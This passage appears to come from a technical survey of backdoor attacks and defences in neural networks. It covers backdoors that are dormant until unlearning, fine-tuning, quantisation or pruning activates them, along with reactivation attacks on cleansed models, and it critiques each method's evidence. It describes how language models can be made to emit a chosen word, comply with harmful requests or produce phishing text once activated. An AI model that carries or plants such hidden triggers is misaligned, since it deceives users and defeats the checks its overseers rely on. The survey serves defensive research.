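Poisoned images made up 1% of the training data and camouflage images 3%. The attacker asked to have 250 camouflage images deleted from CIFAR-10 and 150 from ImageNet-10. Zhao and colleagues tried SISA and two approximate methods: First-Order, which trains in reverse on the deleted images, and PUMA, which reweights the remaining data to compensate for their removal.

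| Dataset and unlearning method | ASR before → after (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SISA | 8.9 → 89.0 | 91.4 → 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PUMA | 13.7 → 87.0 | 93.4 → 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, First-Order | 12.7 → 87.9 | 93.4 → 83.2 |
| ImageNet-10, SISA | 10.7 → 80.3 | 80.3 → 80.1 |
| ImageNet-10, PUMA | 13.8 → 80.7 | 83.6 → 70.1 |
| ImageNet-10, First-Order | 14.4 → 82.1 | 83.2 → 76.5 |

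The trigger has little effect without the backdoor. In a CIFAR-10 network trained without poison, it sent only 3.9% of images to the target class. But the unlearning procedure itself causes some of the increase in attack success rate (ASR). When Zhao and colleagues applied First-Order unlearning to the clean originals of the camouflage images, ASR still rose from 12.7% to 36.8%.

The main increase is surprisingly large. On CIFAR-10, the camouflage made up 3% of the training set, or 1,500 images, and the attacker deleted only 250 of them. A network trained with 1,000 camouflage images from the start had an ASR of 22%, and one trained with none had 61%. Accurately unlearning 250 images should therefore have raised ASR only slightly. First-Order unlearning probably overshoots, because training in reverse pushes the network away from the camouflage instead of just removing its influence. That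 can't explain the SISA result, since SISA retrains without the deleted images.

Fine-pruning didn't solve the problem before or after activation. In the dormant network, ASR stayed low and clean accuracy stayed high until pruning became severe, so a defender would have seen nothing wrong. After activation, ASR stayed high over a wide range of pruning and fell clearly only when clean accuracy fell too. A more informative test would prune the dormant network and then process the deletions, to see whether pruning had already removed the hidden association.

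Both attacks require the attacker to contribute a noticeable share of the training data (0.8% for BAU on CIFAR-10 and 4% for the clean-label version). The company must also honour deletion requests by updating its deployed model. Shin and Park consider this a serious practical limit, because few services offer unlearning and the attacker must return to make the requests. The most plausible target is a service that trains on user submissions and lets people withdraw them.

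### Screening deletion requests

A company could check each request before acting on it. BAU's poisoned and camouflage images pull the network in opposite directions, so the network should be less certain about camouflage images than about clean ones. Zhang and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the Gini impurity,

$$1-\sum_{c} p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give an impurity of 0.04, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.48.

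A randomly chosen camouflage image had a higher impurity than a randomly chosen clean one 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 77% of the time on Fashion-MNIST. When the data was split into five parts, these figures fell to 79% and 65%. Measuring how much the SISA networks disagree about an image worked better in that setting, at 82% and 84%.

These scores are too unreliable to justify refusing requests, especially where the law gives people a right to deletion. The company could instead use them to decide when to inspect the model after a deletion. The scores may also work less well against the clean-label attack, whose camouflage generator favors images that the network classifies correctly. The company could also delete everything a requester contributed, which would remove the poison along with the camouflage. The attacker would then have to submit the poison and the camouflage from separate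 accounts.

### Making deletion expensive

Poisoned data can also make unlearning slow without planting a backdoor. Certified unlearning guarantees that the updated model is statistically almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked a certified method for linear models that makes a quick approximate update after each request. The method keeps a running bound on its total error and retrains from scratch when the bound passes a limit. Each deletion adds

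$$\gamma\,\lVert X\rVert_2\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2\,\lVert X\Delta\theta\rVert_2$$

where $X$ is the remaining data, $\Delta\theta$ the change in the weights, and $\gamma$ a constant that depends on the loss. Because $\Delta\theta$ appears twice, an example whose removal moves the weights three times as far in the same direction uses up nine times as much of the error allowance. An allowance that covers 100 ordinary deletions would cover only 11 of these.

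The attacker therefore makes small changes to their own examples so that removing them moves the weights as far as possible. Across four datasets, this cut the number of deletion requests the system could handle between retrainings by 67% to 94%. A logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s normally handled 132 requests before retraining, but only 8 under attack. If retraining takes 1,000 times as much computation as a quick update, the attack makes the average deletion take about 13 times as much computation. Accuracy was 95.4% with or without the attack, so nothing would look wrong until the requests arrived.

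The attacker must be able to submit data and request its deletion, and must know the type of model, but doesn't need the other users' data, since attacks computed on similar data worked about as well. The experiments covered only logistic regression, and Marchant and colleagues note that certified unlearning for deep networks "remains elusive". A defender can reject examples with unusually large influence or make the model less sensitive to individual examples. But some honest examples also have a large influence, and reducing the model's sensitivity usually lowers its accuracy.

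### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Fine-tuning is much more common than unlearning, and users do it without prompting from the attacker. In Shin and Park's attack, DeferBad, the attacker trains an ordinary backdoor into an image classifier and then retrains only some of its layers to label triggered images correctly. The other layers still respond to the trigger, but the retrained layers cancel that response. Catastrophic forgetting during fine-tuning usually helps remove a backdoor, but here it disrupts the cancellation, because the user's clean data contains no triggered images to maintain it. The backdoor then returns.

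*Poison-then-Hide* uses a similar approach but also simulates the user's fine-tuning to find a trigger that will work afterwards. Its ASR after fine-tuning reached 97% and averaged 57 points higher than before. In one test, the user adapted the model to aerial photographs from a different collection from the attacker's. The trigger then moved 87% of eligible images to the class "parking lot", while the best of the earlier targeted attacks moved 18%. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's data but has to guess the task and target class well enough to collect similar images. That seems realistic for common tasks but much less so for unusual ones.

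These tests also show that ASR can be misleading when it includes images already in the target class. On a medical dataset with only two classes, tumour and no tumour, the latent backdoor had an ASR of 57% when those images were counted, but the model's answer changed to the target class for only 1.9% of the other images.

For language models, the change to the weights can replace the trigger altogether, so that the altered model misbehaves on ordinary prompts. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, repeatedly simulate a short round of fine-tuning while training the model. They minimise

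$$L_{\text{adversarial}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta))$$

where $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning and the loss is low when the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Another term keeps the released model's answers close to those of a normal model. In one test, a small model called Phi-2 mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after a user fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

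The attack's success depended heavily on the user's fine-tuning choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust. After fine-tuning on general instructions, Phi-2 mentioned McDonald's in only 0.6% of its answers. With a Llama model and a medical dataset, the attack success rate was 43.6% at the standard learning rate and 0.6% at twice that rate. An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people can still accept many failures. The attacker needs to control only the published weights, but the method takes a lot of computation, and the tests covered only models with at most 3 billion parameters.

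### Backdoors that compression activates

Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory and computing time. A simple version rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step size $s$:

$$Q(w)=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

With $s=0.1$, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore become the same quantised model, and an attacker can look for one that behaves normally before rounding and maliciously after it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an attack on language models, in which the user activates the malicious behaviour by quantising the model to run it locally.

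An attacker who controls the quantisation step can start from a clean model and choose which way to round each weight. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports an ASR of nearly 100% even at 8 bits, where there is less room to alter the weights than at 4. This attack requires more access, since the user must either use a compromised tool or download a model that the attacker has already quantised. A defender who kept the full-precision weights can check for it by comparing the two versions. If $s=0.1$, for example, ordinary rounding turns a weight of 0.28 into 0.3, so it can't have produced a value of 0.2.

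Some defenders quantise a model to try to disrupt a backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on vision-language models whose weights AI agents had edited to add a backdoor. In one content-moderation model, the attack success rate stayed at 100% after both 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation. Where quantisation did stop a backdoor, it also ruined the model's answers to clean inputs, although the unedited models still worked after the same quantisation.

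Attackers can also use pruning meant for compression to switch on unwanted behaviour. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) first estimate which weights of a language model a user's pruning tool will remove. They train the behaviour into weights that the tool should keep, then cancel it by training a small set of weights that the tool should remove. When pruning removes those weights, the behaviour returns. The pruning-aware attack of 2018 also relied on predicting what the defender would delete, but it put harmless decoys in those parts of the model.

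Before pruning, one 7-billion-parameter model included the attacker's chosen word in 0.1% of its answers. After a common method called Wanda removed half of its weights, the word appeared in 99.5%. With SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, the word appeared in 62.1%. The attacker must control the published model and know the popular pruning methods, but doesn't need to know which one the user will pick. The attack is realistic for downloaded models because vLLM, a widely used program for running them, supports the methods tested. The experiments tested pruning for compression, so they don't show that a method designed to remove backdoors, such as ANP, would activate one.

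Users can reduce the risk if they know what behaviour to expect. In another test, the attacked model complied with harmful requests after pruning. Using example refusals to choose which weights to prune cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 86.7% to 3.7% under SparseGPT, but only from 93.0% to 90.3% under Wanda. Fine-tuning a pruned model on a mixture that included refusals brought ASR close to zero within five training steps.

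### Testing the model that people will actually use

A defender who inspects only the full-precision model can miss a backdoor that quantisation activates, but detectors can also miss backdoors in the quantised model. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five defences as detectors on two networks with BadNets backdoors. After 8-bit quantisation, all five missed both backdoors, while ASR stayed above 99%. Four of the five had already missed both at full precision, so the evidence that quantisation hinders detection is limited to Neural Cleanse, which had flagged both networks before quantisation.

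In the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse found a patch of size 216 for the target class, compared with a median of 282 across all classes. After 8-bit quantisation, it returned 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute this to the rougher loss surface that rounding creates. A simpler explanation is that the search never ran properly, because it needs gradients, which current tools don't directly support for quantised models, according to *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection*. At 4 bits, which Pandey and Ye only simulated, Neural Cleanse still flagged the traffic-sign network. It missed the CIFAR-10 backdoor, but that network's clean accuracy had also fallen from 91% to 53%.

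Other detectors can fail for similarly simple reasons. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) found that two of the four detectors it tested missed a plain white-square trigger after quantisation. One of them, MNTD, is designed for continuous output scores, but the quantised models output whole numbers from −128 to 127.

Pandey and Ye recommend running defences before quantisation, then checking them again on the exact configuration that users will run. The same applies to fine-tuning, pruning and data deletion, since each produces new weights. For their own attack, Gloaguen and colleagues suggest an early check that takes less compute than a full round of fine-tuning. Adding noise to a copy of the model, or quantising it, may reveal the hidden behaviour.

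The right final test depends on the attack. The fine-tuning and pruning attacks on language models cause misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, so an ordinary safety evaluation of the final model has a good chance of finding them. A model altered by BAU or DeferBad still gives correct answers on clean images, so the defender has to search the final model for a trigger, using a tool known to work on models in that format.

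## Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

A low attack success rate after cleansing shows only that the original trigger rarely works any more. Two papers from 2024 tested for remnants of the backdoor by training cleansed models a little further and by altering the trigger, and both concluded that much of it remained. The results from further training support that conclusion better than the results from altered triggers.

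### Relearning from a handful of images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a network with remnants of a backdoor should relearn it faster than a clean network learns it. They tested five methods, including FST, which several of them had developed.

The retuning attack trains a cleansed CIFAR-10 model for five epochs on 1,000 images. Only a few of these carry the trigger and the attacker's label: five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA, and two for LC, a clean-label attack. The rest are ordinary images that keep clean accuracy up.

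They ran the same procedure on two models for comparison. One was a network trained only on clean data. The other came from exact purification, in which the defender fine-tunes the backdoored network on images that carry the real trigger but have correct labels. A defender could do this only if they knew the trigger, but it provides an example of a very good repair. The table gives the ASR in percent before and after retuning, for a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training images poisoned.

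| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
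| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

Min and colleagues report an average rise of about 82 points for ANP and 85 for FST. Clean accuracy stayed above 91% in every model in the table, so a user checking only clean accuracy would not have noticed the rise.

The usual measurement, attack success rate (ASR) before retuning, can miss a backdoor that survives removal. Models cleansed with FST had a mean ASR of 0.66% before retuning, slightly below the clean network's 0.72%. After retuning, their mean ASR was 94%, compared with 3% for the clean network.

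The backdoor did not always come back. In a ResNet-50 cleansed with I-BAU, the BadNets ASR rose only from 1.2% to 17.9%. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training images, retuning a ResNet-18 cleansed with ANP left the Blended ASR at 0.8%, below the clean network's 2.8%. So ANP may have removed the Blended backdoor in that case, although it failed to do so at higher poisoning rates.

### What retuning measures

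Min and colleagues used only five poisoned BadNets images because ten would have significantly raised the clean network's ASR too. The test therefore measures how much more readily a cleansed network learns the backdoor than a clean one does, and it works only in the narrow range where there are enough images for the cleansed network to learn it but too few for the clean one.

Retuning is therefore a less alarming attack than it appears from the table. Someone who can slip five poisoned images into a user's later training data can probably add ten or twenty, and could then plant a BadNets backdoor in a clean model. But retuning is still a useful test of whether a repair worked. The clean network was retuned on the same images for the same five epochs and didn't learn the backdoor, so the retuning data alone can't explain the result.

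The comparison with a clean network leaves another explanation open. The pruning or unusual fine-tuning used in cleansing might itself make a network quicker to learn any new shortcut, whether or not it retains the old one. A tester could check this by retuning the cleansed network with a trigger the attacker never used, or by putting a clean network through the same cleansing before retuning it. Min and colleagues report neither test.

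Exact purification helps a little here, since the network it produces also started with the backdoor and was fine-tuned. But that network had been trained to give correct answers on inputs with the same trigger that retuning was meant to restore. Its low ASR could mean either that the backdoor was gone or that the network had learned to resist this trigger.

A later paper, *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), came closer to the missing comparison with an experiment on a language model. It cleansed a backdoored adapter, a small set of extra weights that users attach to a large model, until its ASR was 0%. One epoch of training on five poisoned examples then raised the ASR to 100%. The same training left ASR at 0% in the base model and in a model with an adapter trained on harmless data, so having a trained adapter wasn't enough to make the model learn the backdoor quickly. In a second test,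 where the backdoor produced phishing messages in Chinese, the cleansed model again reached 100%, but the base model reached 25%, so five examples were enough to partly teach the backdoor to a model that had never had it.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) used retuning to compare repairs of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. After fine-pruning or CLP, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high ASR. ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor has taken over. The comparison also included the undefended model, but a clean model would have been a more useful baseline, because 50 samples might be enough to plant a new backdoor in a clean model.

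### Turning a weight change into an image change

An attacker usually can't retrain a model that somebody else has repaired and put into use. Min and colleagues therefore looked for a change to the input that has the same effect as retuning. Their query-based reactivation attack trains a small network $\phi$ that computes a separate change for each image, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_c}\Big[S\big(f(W_{ra};x),\;f(W_p;\,x+\epsilon\,\phi(x))\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(f(W_e;\,x+\epsilon\,\phi(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

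Here $W_p$ are the cleansed weights, $W_{ra}$ the weights after retuning, and $W_e$ the weights from exact purification. The set $D_c$ holds 500 clean images and 500 with the trigger, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to 16 of 255 brightness levels. $S$ measures the difference between two outputs. The first term makes the cleansed model's output on the altered image match the retuned model's output on the original. For a triggered image, that output is the target class.

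They added the second term because, with the first term alone, the altered images also fooled clean networks, much as ordinary adversarial perturbations would. The second term penalises changes that fool the exactly purified model, which stands in for a clean one.

With both terms, ASR rose by an average of 66 points on the cleansed CIFAR-10 models but stayed low on clean networks. When $\phi$ altered images without a trigger, the cleansed models seldom assigned them to the target class. Min and colleagues conclude that the changes $\phi$ makes reflect what retuning does to the weights and are not typical adversarial perturbations.

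The result for images without a trigger is weak evidence for this. The network $\phi$ takes the whole image as input, including any trigger, so it could learn to recognise the trigger and compute an adversarial change only when the trigger is there. The objective encourages this behaviour, because half of the images in $D_c$ are clean and have to keep their correct answers.

The low attack success rate on clean networks is better evidence, since the attack didn't train on those networks. It shows that some changes fool a cleansed model without fooling a clean one. But a search for changes that fool one network but not another might succeed with many pairs of networks. Running the search with a clean network in place of the cleansed one would have shown how often that happens.

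The attack also needs the cleansed weights, not just query access, because its objective includes the output of the retuned model, which can't be made without them. An outsider would have to cleanse and retune a substitute model and hope that the changes computed on it also worked on the real model. Min and colleagues tested something similar by applying changes computed for one cleansing method to models cleansed with the others, and ASR averaged 32%. That is far above the few percent that the original trigger achieved, but about half of what the changes achieved against the model they were computed for.

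### Measuring the activity that remains

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu and colleagues use a backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) to measure how closely a cleansed network's internal response to triggered images still matches the backdoored network's.

To compute it, they use TAC to pick out the neurons in each layer of the backdoored network that react most to the trigger. They then run triggered images through the backdoored network $A$, the cleansed network $D$ and a clean network $C$, and record the outputs of the neurons at those positions. A standard similarity score, centred kernel alignment, compares the recordings by checking whether two networks treat the same images as alike. Writing $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ for the similarity of $D$ and $A$ in layer $l$, the coefficient over $N$ layers is

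$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

The backdoored network scores 1 by construction, and the clean network scores 0. Suppose that in one layer the cleansed network has a similarity of 0.8 to the backdoored network, and the clean network has a similarity of 0.3 to it. Any network's similarity to itself is 1, so the layer contributes $(0.8-0.3)/(1-0.3)\approx 0.71$.

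Cleansed models with an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero often had a high backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). BEC was highest after FST, which replaces the last layer, and lower after I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU. SAU trains a model to ignore small changes that fool both the original model and the repaired one. For most attacks, BEC also correlated strongly with how well an altered trigger worked on the model. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the repairs left the backdoors dormant rather than eliminating them.

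A high BEC could also arise because the cleansed network is made from the backdoored one and shares most of its weights, whereas the clean network comes from a separate training run. The neuron at a given position can learn a different function in each run. Even after a perfect repair, the cleansed network would therefore resemble the backdoored one more closely than the clean network does. An exactly purified copy of the backdoored network would be a better zero point for the BEC.

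The correlation between BEC and the altered triggers' success has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues note that the methods with a low BEC resemble adversarial training. Such methods should make a network harder to fool with any small change, whether or not it has a backdoor. This would make the two correlate even if neither caused the other.

Computing BEC requires the real trigger, the backdoored network and a clean network, so it is a research tool, and defenders can't optimise it directly.

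### Altering the trigger

For the reactivation attack itself, Zhu and colleagues keep the original trigger $\xi$ and search for one small addition $\Delta$ that makes it work again on every image:

$$\min_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le r}\;\sum_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_{\xi+\Delta}),t\big)-\lambda\log\big(1-\max_{k\neq t}p_k(x_{\xi+\Delta})\big)\Big]$$

The first term favours the target class $t$, and the second lowers the probability $p_k$ of its strongest rival. In the main tests, $r$ allowed each pixel to change by 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 of 255 levels. The attacker had 1,000 triggered images.

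An attacker with the model's weights can follow the gradient to find $\Delta$. An attacker who can only submit images and read the model's scores has to search at random. The random search changes square regions of $\Delta$, keeps a change if the loss falls, and makes up to 10,000 queries per image.

The table gives mean ASR in percent over seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. For the control in the last row, Zhu and colleagues ran the same searches on networks that never had a backdoor.

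| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, with weights | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 |
| NAD | 29.0 | 97.2 | 54.0 |
| I-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| FT-SAM | 4.3 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |
| Mean of the six | 17.0 | 93.9 | 59.9 |
| Clean network | – | 85.0 | 57.0 |

Without the last row, cleansing appears to have failed comprehensively. The original trigger's mean ASR of 17% makes the defences look less effective than they were, because it includes four backdoors that Neural Cleanse left untouched. For the four methods that reduced average ASR to single figures, the mean rose from 3.9% to 92% when the attacker used the model's weights and to 58% when the attacker used queries.

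Random search didn't always help the attacker, who would sometimes have done better to keep the original trigger. On the Blended network cleansed with NAD, the original trigger still worked on 48% of images, but the altered one worked on only 14%, presumably because the search began with an arbitrary change that weakened the trigger and later changes didn't make up for it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who have neither the defended model's weights nor unlimited queries to it. These attackers cleanse their own copies of the backdoored model and compute the altered trigger on those. With copies cleansed by Neural Cleanse, NAD and I-BAU, the altered trigger reached an ASR of 81% on models defended with SAU and 70% on models defended with FST. The paper's comparison with clean networks doesn't cover this version of the attack.

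In tests on CLIP, four attacks made the model label triggered images "banana". After repair by ordinary fine-tuning, an attacker with access to the weights could alter the trigger and raise the mean attack success rate from 57% to 92%. After CleanCLIP, a repair designed for such models, the same approach raised the rate from 27% to 80%.

### Would the same search fool a clean model?

The search also often succeeded in the clean networks used as a control, so its success in a cleansed network does not by itself show that the backdoor survived. On CIFAR-10, the search with access to the weights succeeded on 85% of images in clean networks and 94% in cleansed ones. With queries only, it succeeded on 57% and 60%, respectively.

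Most of that three-point gap comes from the four networks that Neural Cleanse left untouched, where the altered trigger worked well, as expected. The other five methods average 57.6%, against 57.0% for the clean networks. The SAU models, at 43%, were harder to attack than the clean networks. So the query-only results on CIFAR-10 provide almost no evidence of a surviving backdoor.

The gap was wider elsewhere and widest on Tiny ImageNet. The next table gives mean ASR in percent for clean and cleansed networks. VGG is an older image classifier design.

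| Network and dataset | With weights: clean / cleansed | Queries only: clean / cleansed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 / 93.9 | 57.0 / 59.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 / 71.0 | 14.0 / 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3 / 67.1 | 50.9 / 61.8 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 / 85.2 | 43.6 / 51.0 |

The Tiny ImageNet figures support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that cleansed models are significantly more vulnerable than clean ones. Adversarial perturbations that work equally well on any network can't easily explain a gap of 31 points. But the gap could still reflect a general weakness that cleansing introduces, such as overfitting to a small set of clean images. The clean networks in this comparison hadn't been cleansed, so the result can't separate that weakness from remnants of the backdoor.

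The difference between the two success rates also doesn't measure how much of the backdoor remains. A search that succeeds 85% of the time on a clean network by exploiting ordinary weaknesses may instead exploit the old backdoor in a network that still has one. At such high success rates, the test can't distinguish these cases. Testing smaller changes would be more informative. Zhu and colleagues found that a tight limit on the size of the change makes high success rates hard to reach, while a loose one brings ASR close to 100% against every defence. A tester could therefore find the smallest change that works on a cleansed network and compare it with the smallest that works on a clean one.

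Zhu and colleagues partly do this in slides for the NeurIPS conference, where they compare the altered trigger with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change computed without the trigger. Starting from the original trigger made it easier and faster to find a change with a high ASR. The altered trigger also resisted random noise better and produced activations in the model much like those of the original backdoor.

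The faster search is good evidence that the trigger still gives the attacker some advantage. The similar activation is weaker evidence, because the altered trigger contains the original one, and two inputs with the same patch should cause similar activity in any network.

Reactivation rates are easy to misread without a clean network for comparison. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested its own pruning method on traffic signs, against an attacker with unlimited queries who computed a separate change for each image. ASR stayed below 50% in half of the cases, and the method was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and slightly more vulnerable than SAU. On the same dataset, Zhu and colleagues' query-only search reached 51% on clean networks. The two attacks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a reactivation rate near 50% may be no higher than the rate for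 a clean network.

The search is also hard to block. Zhu and colleagues tried adding random noise to each query, and their figures suggest that the attack mostly survives this, although they write that the noise limits it. Enough noise to cut an FT-SAM model's clean accuracy to 70% still left an ASR of 75%, and less noise hardly affected the attack.

### How far cleansing moves the weights

The retuning results still need an explanation, because clean networks did not relearn the backdoor and cleansed ones did. Min and colleagues looked for it on the straight line between the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the cleansed weights $W_1$, by measuring the error of the mixed model

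$$(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

for values of $t$ between 0 and 1. If a weight is 2.0 in the backdoored model and 1.0 in the cleansed one, it is 1.6 at $t=0.4$. This technique comes from research on linear mode connectivity. Two sets of weights are linearly connected if the error doesn't rise anywhere on the line between them, and researchers then describe them as lying in the same basin of the loss.

On clean images, the error hardly changed along the line, as Pham and colleagues also found. With ordinary cleansing methods, ASR on triggered images rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, ASR was still 2% or below at that point, and the backdoor returned only when the backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

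Min and colleagues also interpolated linearly between the weights of the ordinarily cleansed models and those of the exactly purified one. ASR stayed low throughout, so these models seem to share a region of weights in which the backdoor doesn't work. The ordinary methods apparently stop just inside this region, once ASR is low, and a little retraining is enough to take the model out again. Exact purification moves the model further in. On this account, loss on clean images stays low along the path from a backdoored model to a cleansed one, but behaviour on triggered images changes sharply somewhere along it. How well a repair withstands retraining would then depend on how far past that point it has moved the model.

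BTI-DBF works almost the same way as exact purification, training on triggered images with correct labels, but it has to reconstruct the trigger. Retuning restored backdoors in models cleaned with BTI-DBF nearly as well as in models cleaned by methods that never look for a trigger. Correct labels are evidently not enough to protect a model if the reconstructed trigger misses part of what the network learned.

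### Pushing the model further away

A correlation between distance and resistance doesn't show that moving the weights further would help. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the defence that Min and colleagues propose, puts this to the test. It trains on clean images and on BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggered images, all with correct labels, but calculates the loss at a point some way back towards the backdoored model:

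$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\Big(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2};\,x\Big),\,y\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose the current weights are a distance of 2 from the backdoored ones, and $\rho=0.5$. PAM then evaluates the model a quarter of the way back to the backdoored weights. The backdoor is stronger there, so the reconstructed triggers cause more errors and produce larger gradients, which PAM uses to update the current weights. Training can't stop as soon as ASR is low at the current weights, because ASR also has to be low a step closer to the backdoored model. FT-SAM takes a similar temporary step before each update, but in the direction that most harms performance on clean data.

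In the ResNet-18 tests above, PAM left a mean ASR of 2.2%, which rose to 4.6% after retuning. With exact purification, the mean rose from 1.3% to 2.2%. PAM reduced clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. To check whether the reconstructed images explained the improvement, Min and colleagues combined them with FT-SAM's technique instead, and retuning then restored ASR to at least 92% for all four attacks.

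Varying $\rho$ gives the best evidence that distance matters. These are their results for the Blended attack.

| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy before retuning (%) | ASR before → after retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 → 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 → 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 → 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 92.1 | 0.5 → 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 → 0.3 |

A larger step cost up to 2 points of clean accuracy and made the backdoor progressively harder to bring back.

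PAM did less well on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, mean ASR after retuning was 7.5%, with SSBA at 14.3%, and clean accuracy dropped by almost 5 points. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks (0.5 for Blended and SSBA, 0.9 for BadNets and LC), which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. A defender could instead follow their suggestion to raise $\rho$ until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. Judging by the table, any value from 0.5 upwards would probably have been adequate for Blended.

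PAM's greater weakness is that it depends on BTI-DBF to supply the triggers. BTI-DBF failed completely against Blended and Grond in Xu and Koffas's tests, and if PAM calculates its path from the wrong trigger, it may not move the model away from the actual backdoor.

### A definition of complete unlearning

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* also argues that relying on BTI-DBF limits PAM against backdoors whose features are entangled with those of the normal task. It treats a model's history as three tasks learned in sequence: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. It calls unlearning complete if no effect of the backdoor remains and the model does about as well on the clean task as a clean model would.

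The paper then derives that the third task, unlearning, should be closely aligned with the backdoor, because networks forget an old task most when a new one changes the same features and weights. The unlearning task should also be orthogonal to the clean task, so that learning it leaves the clean task undisturbed. Fine-tuning on clean images does nearly the reverse. Similarly, Pawelczyk and colleagues explained the failures of approximate unlearning by suggesting that clean data may never move the weights in the direction that removes the poison.

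In practice, the defender needs altered images that resemble the attacker's triggered ones but still show their original subject. BI-BAU, the paper's method, searches for them without knowing the trigger. It alternates between estimating the most likely alterations for the model's current weights and training the model to classify the altered images correctly. I-BAU instead looks for whatever change causes the most errors, which may have nothing to do with the backdoor. One version of BI-BAU also works without knowing the target class.

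The paper reports that BI-BAU worked against a wide range of attacks, including ones that entangle the backdoor with the normal task, and that the attack success rate stayed low even after reactivation attacks.

The condition is necessary for complete unlearning, but the paper doesn't present it as sufficient. It may also be impossible to meet in full. If an attacker has trained the backdoor and the normal task to share neurons, as Grond does, a task closely aligned with the backdoor can't be entirely orthogonal to the normal task. The defender would then have to accept some loss of clean accuracy or some remnant of the backdoor.

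## Do backdoors in language models survive fine-tuning and safety training?

Most of the evidence so far concerns image classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an attacker can aim for almost any behaviour, such as gibberish, a harmful answer, insecure code or a command that runs on the user's computer. A defender therefore can't try every possible target in turn, as Neural Cleanse does with an image classifier's classes, and would have to guess which behaviour the attacker chose before searching for inputs that cause it.

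The trigger is also harder to find. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, triggers now include long text templates, topics and changes of language as well as single tokens. A defender could try every one-word trigger from a 30,000-word vocabulary, but not all 27 trillion possible three-word phrases.

Attack success rate (ASR) also needs a new definition for each attack. Researchers may look for an exact phrase or ask a second model whether an answer is harmful. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so ASR depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

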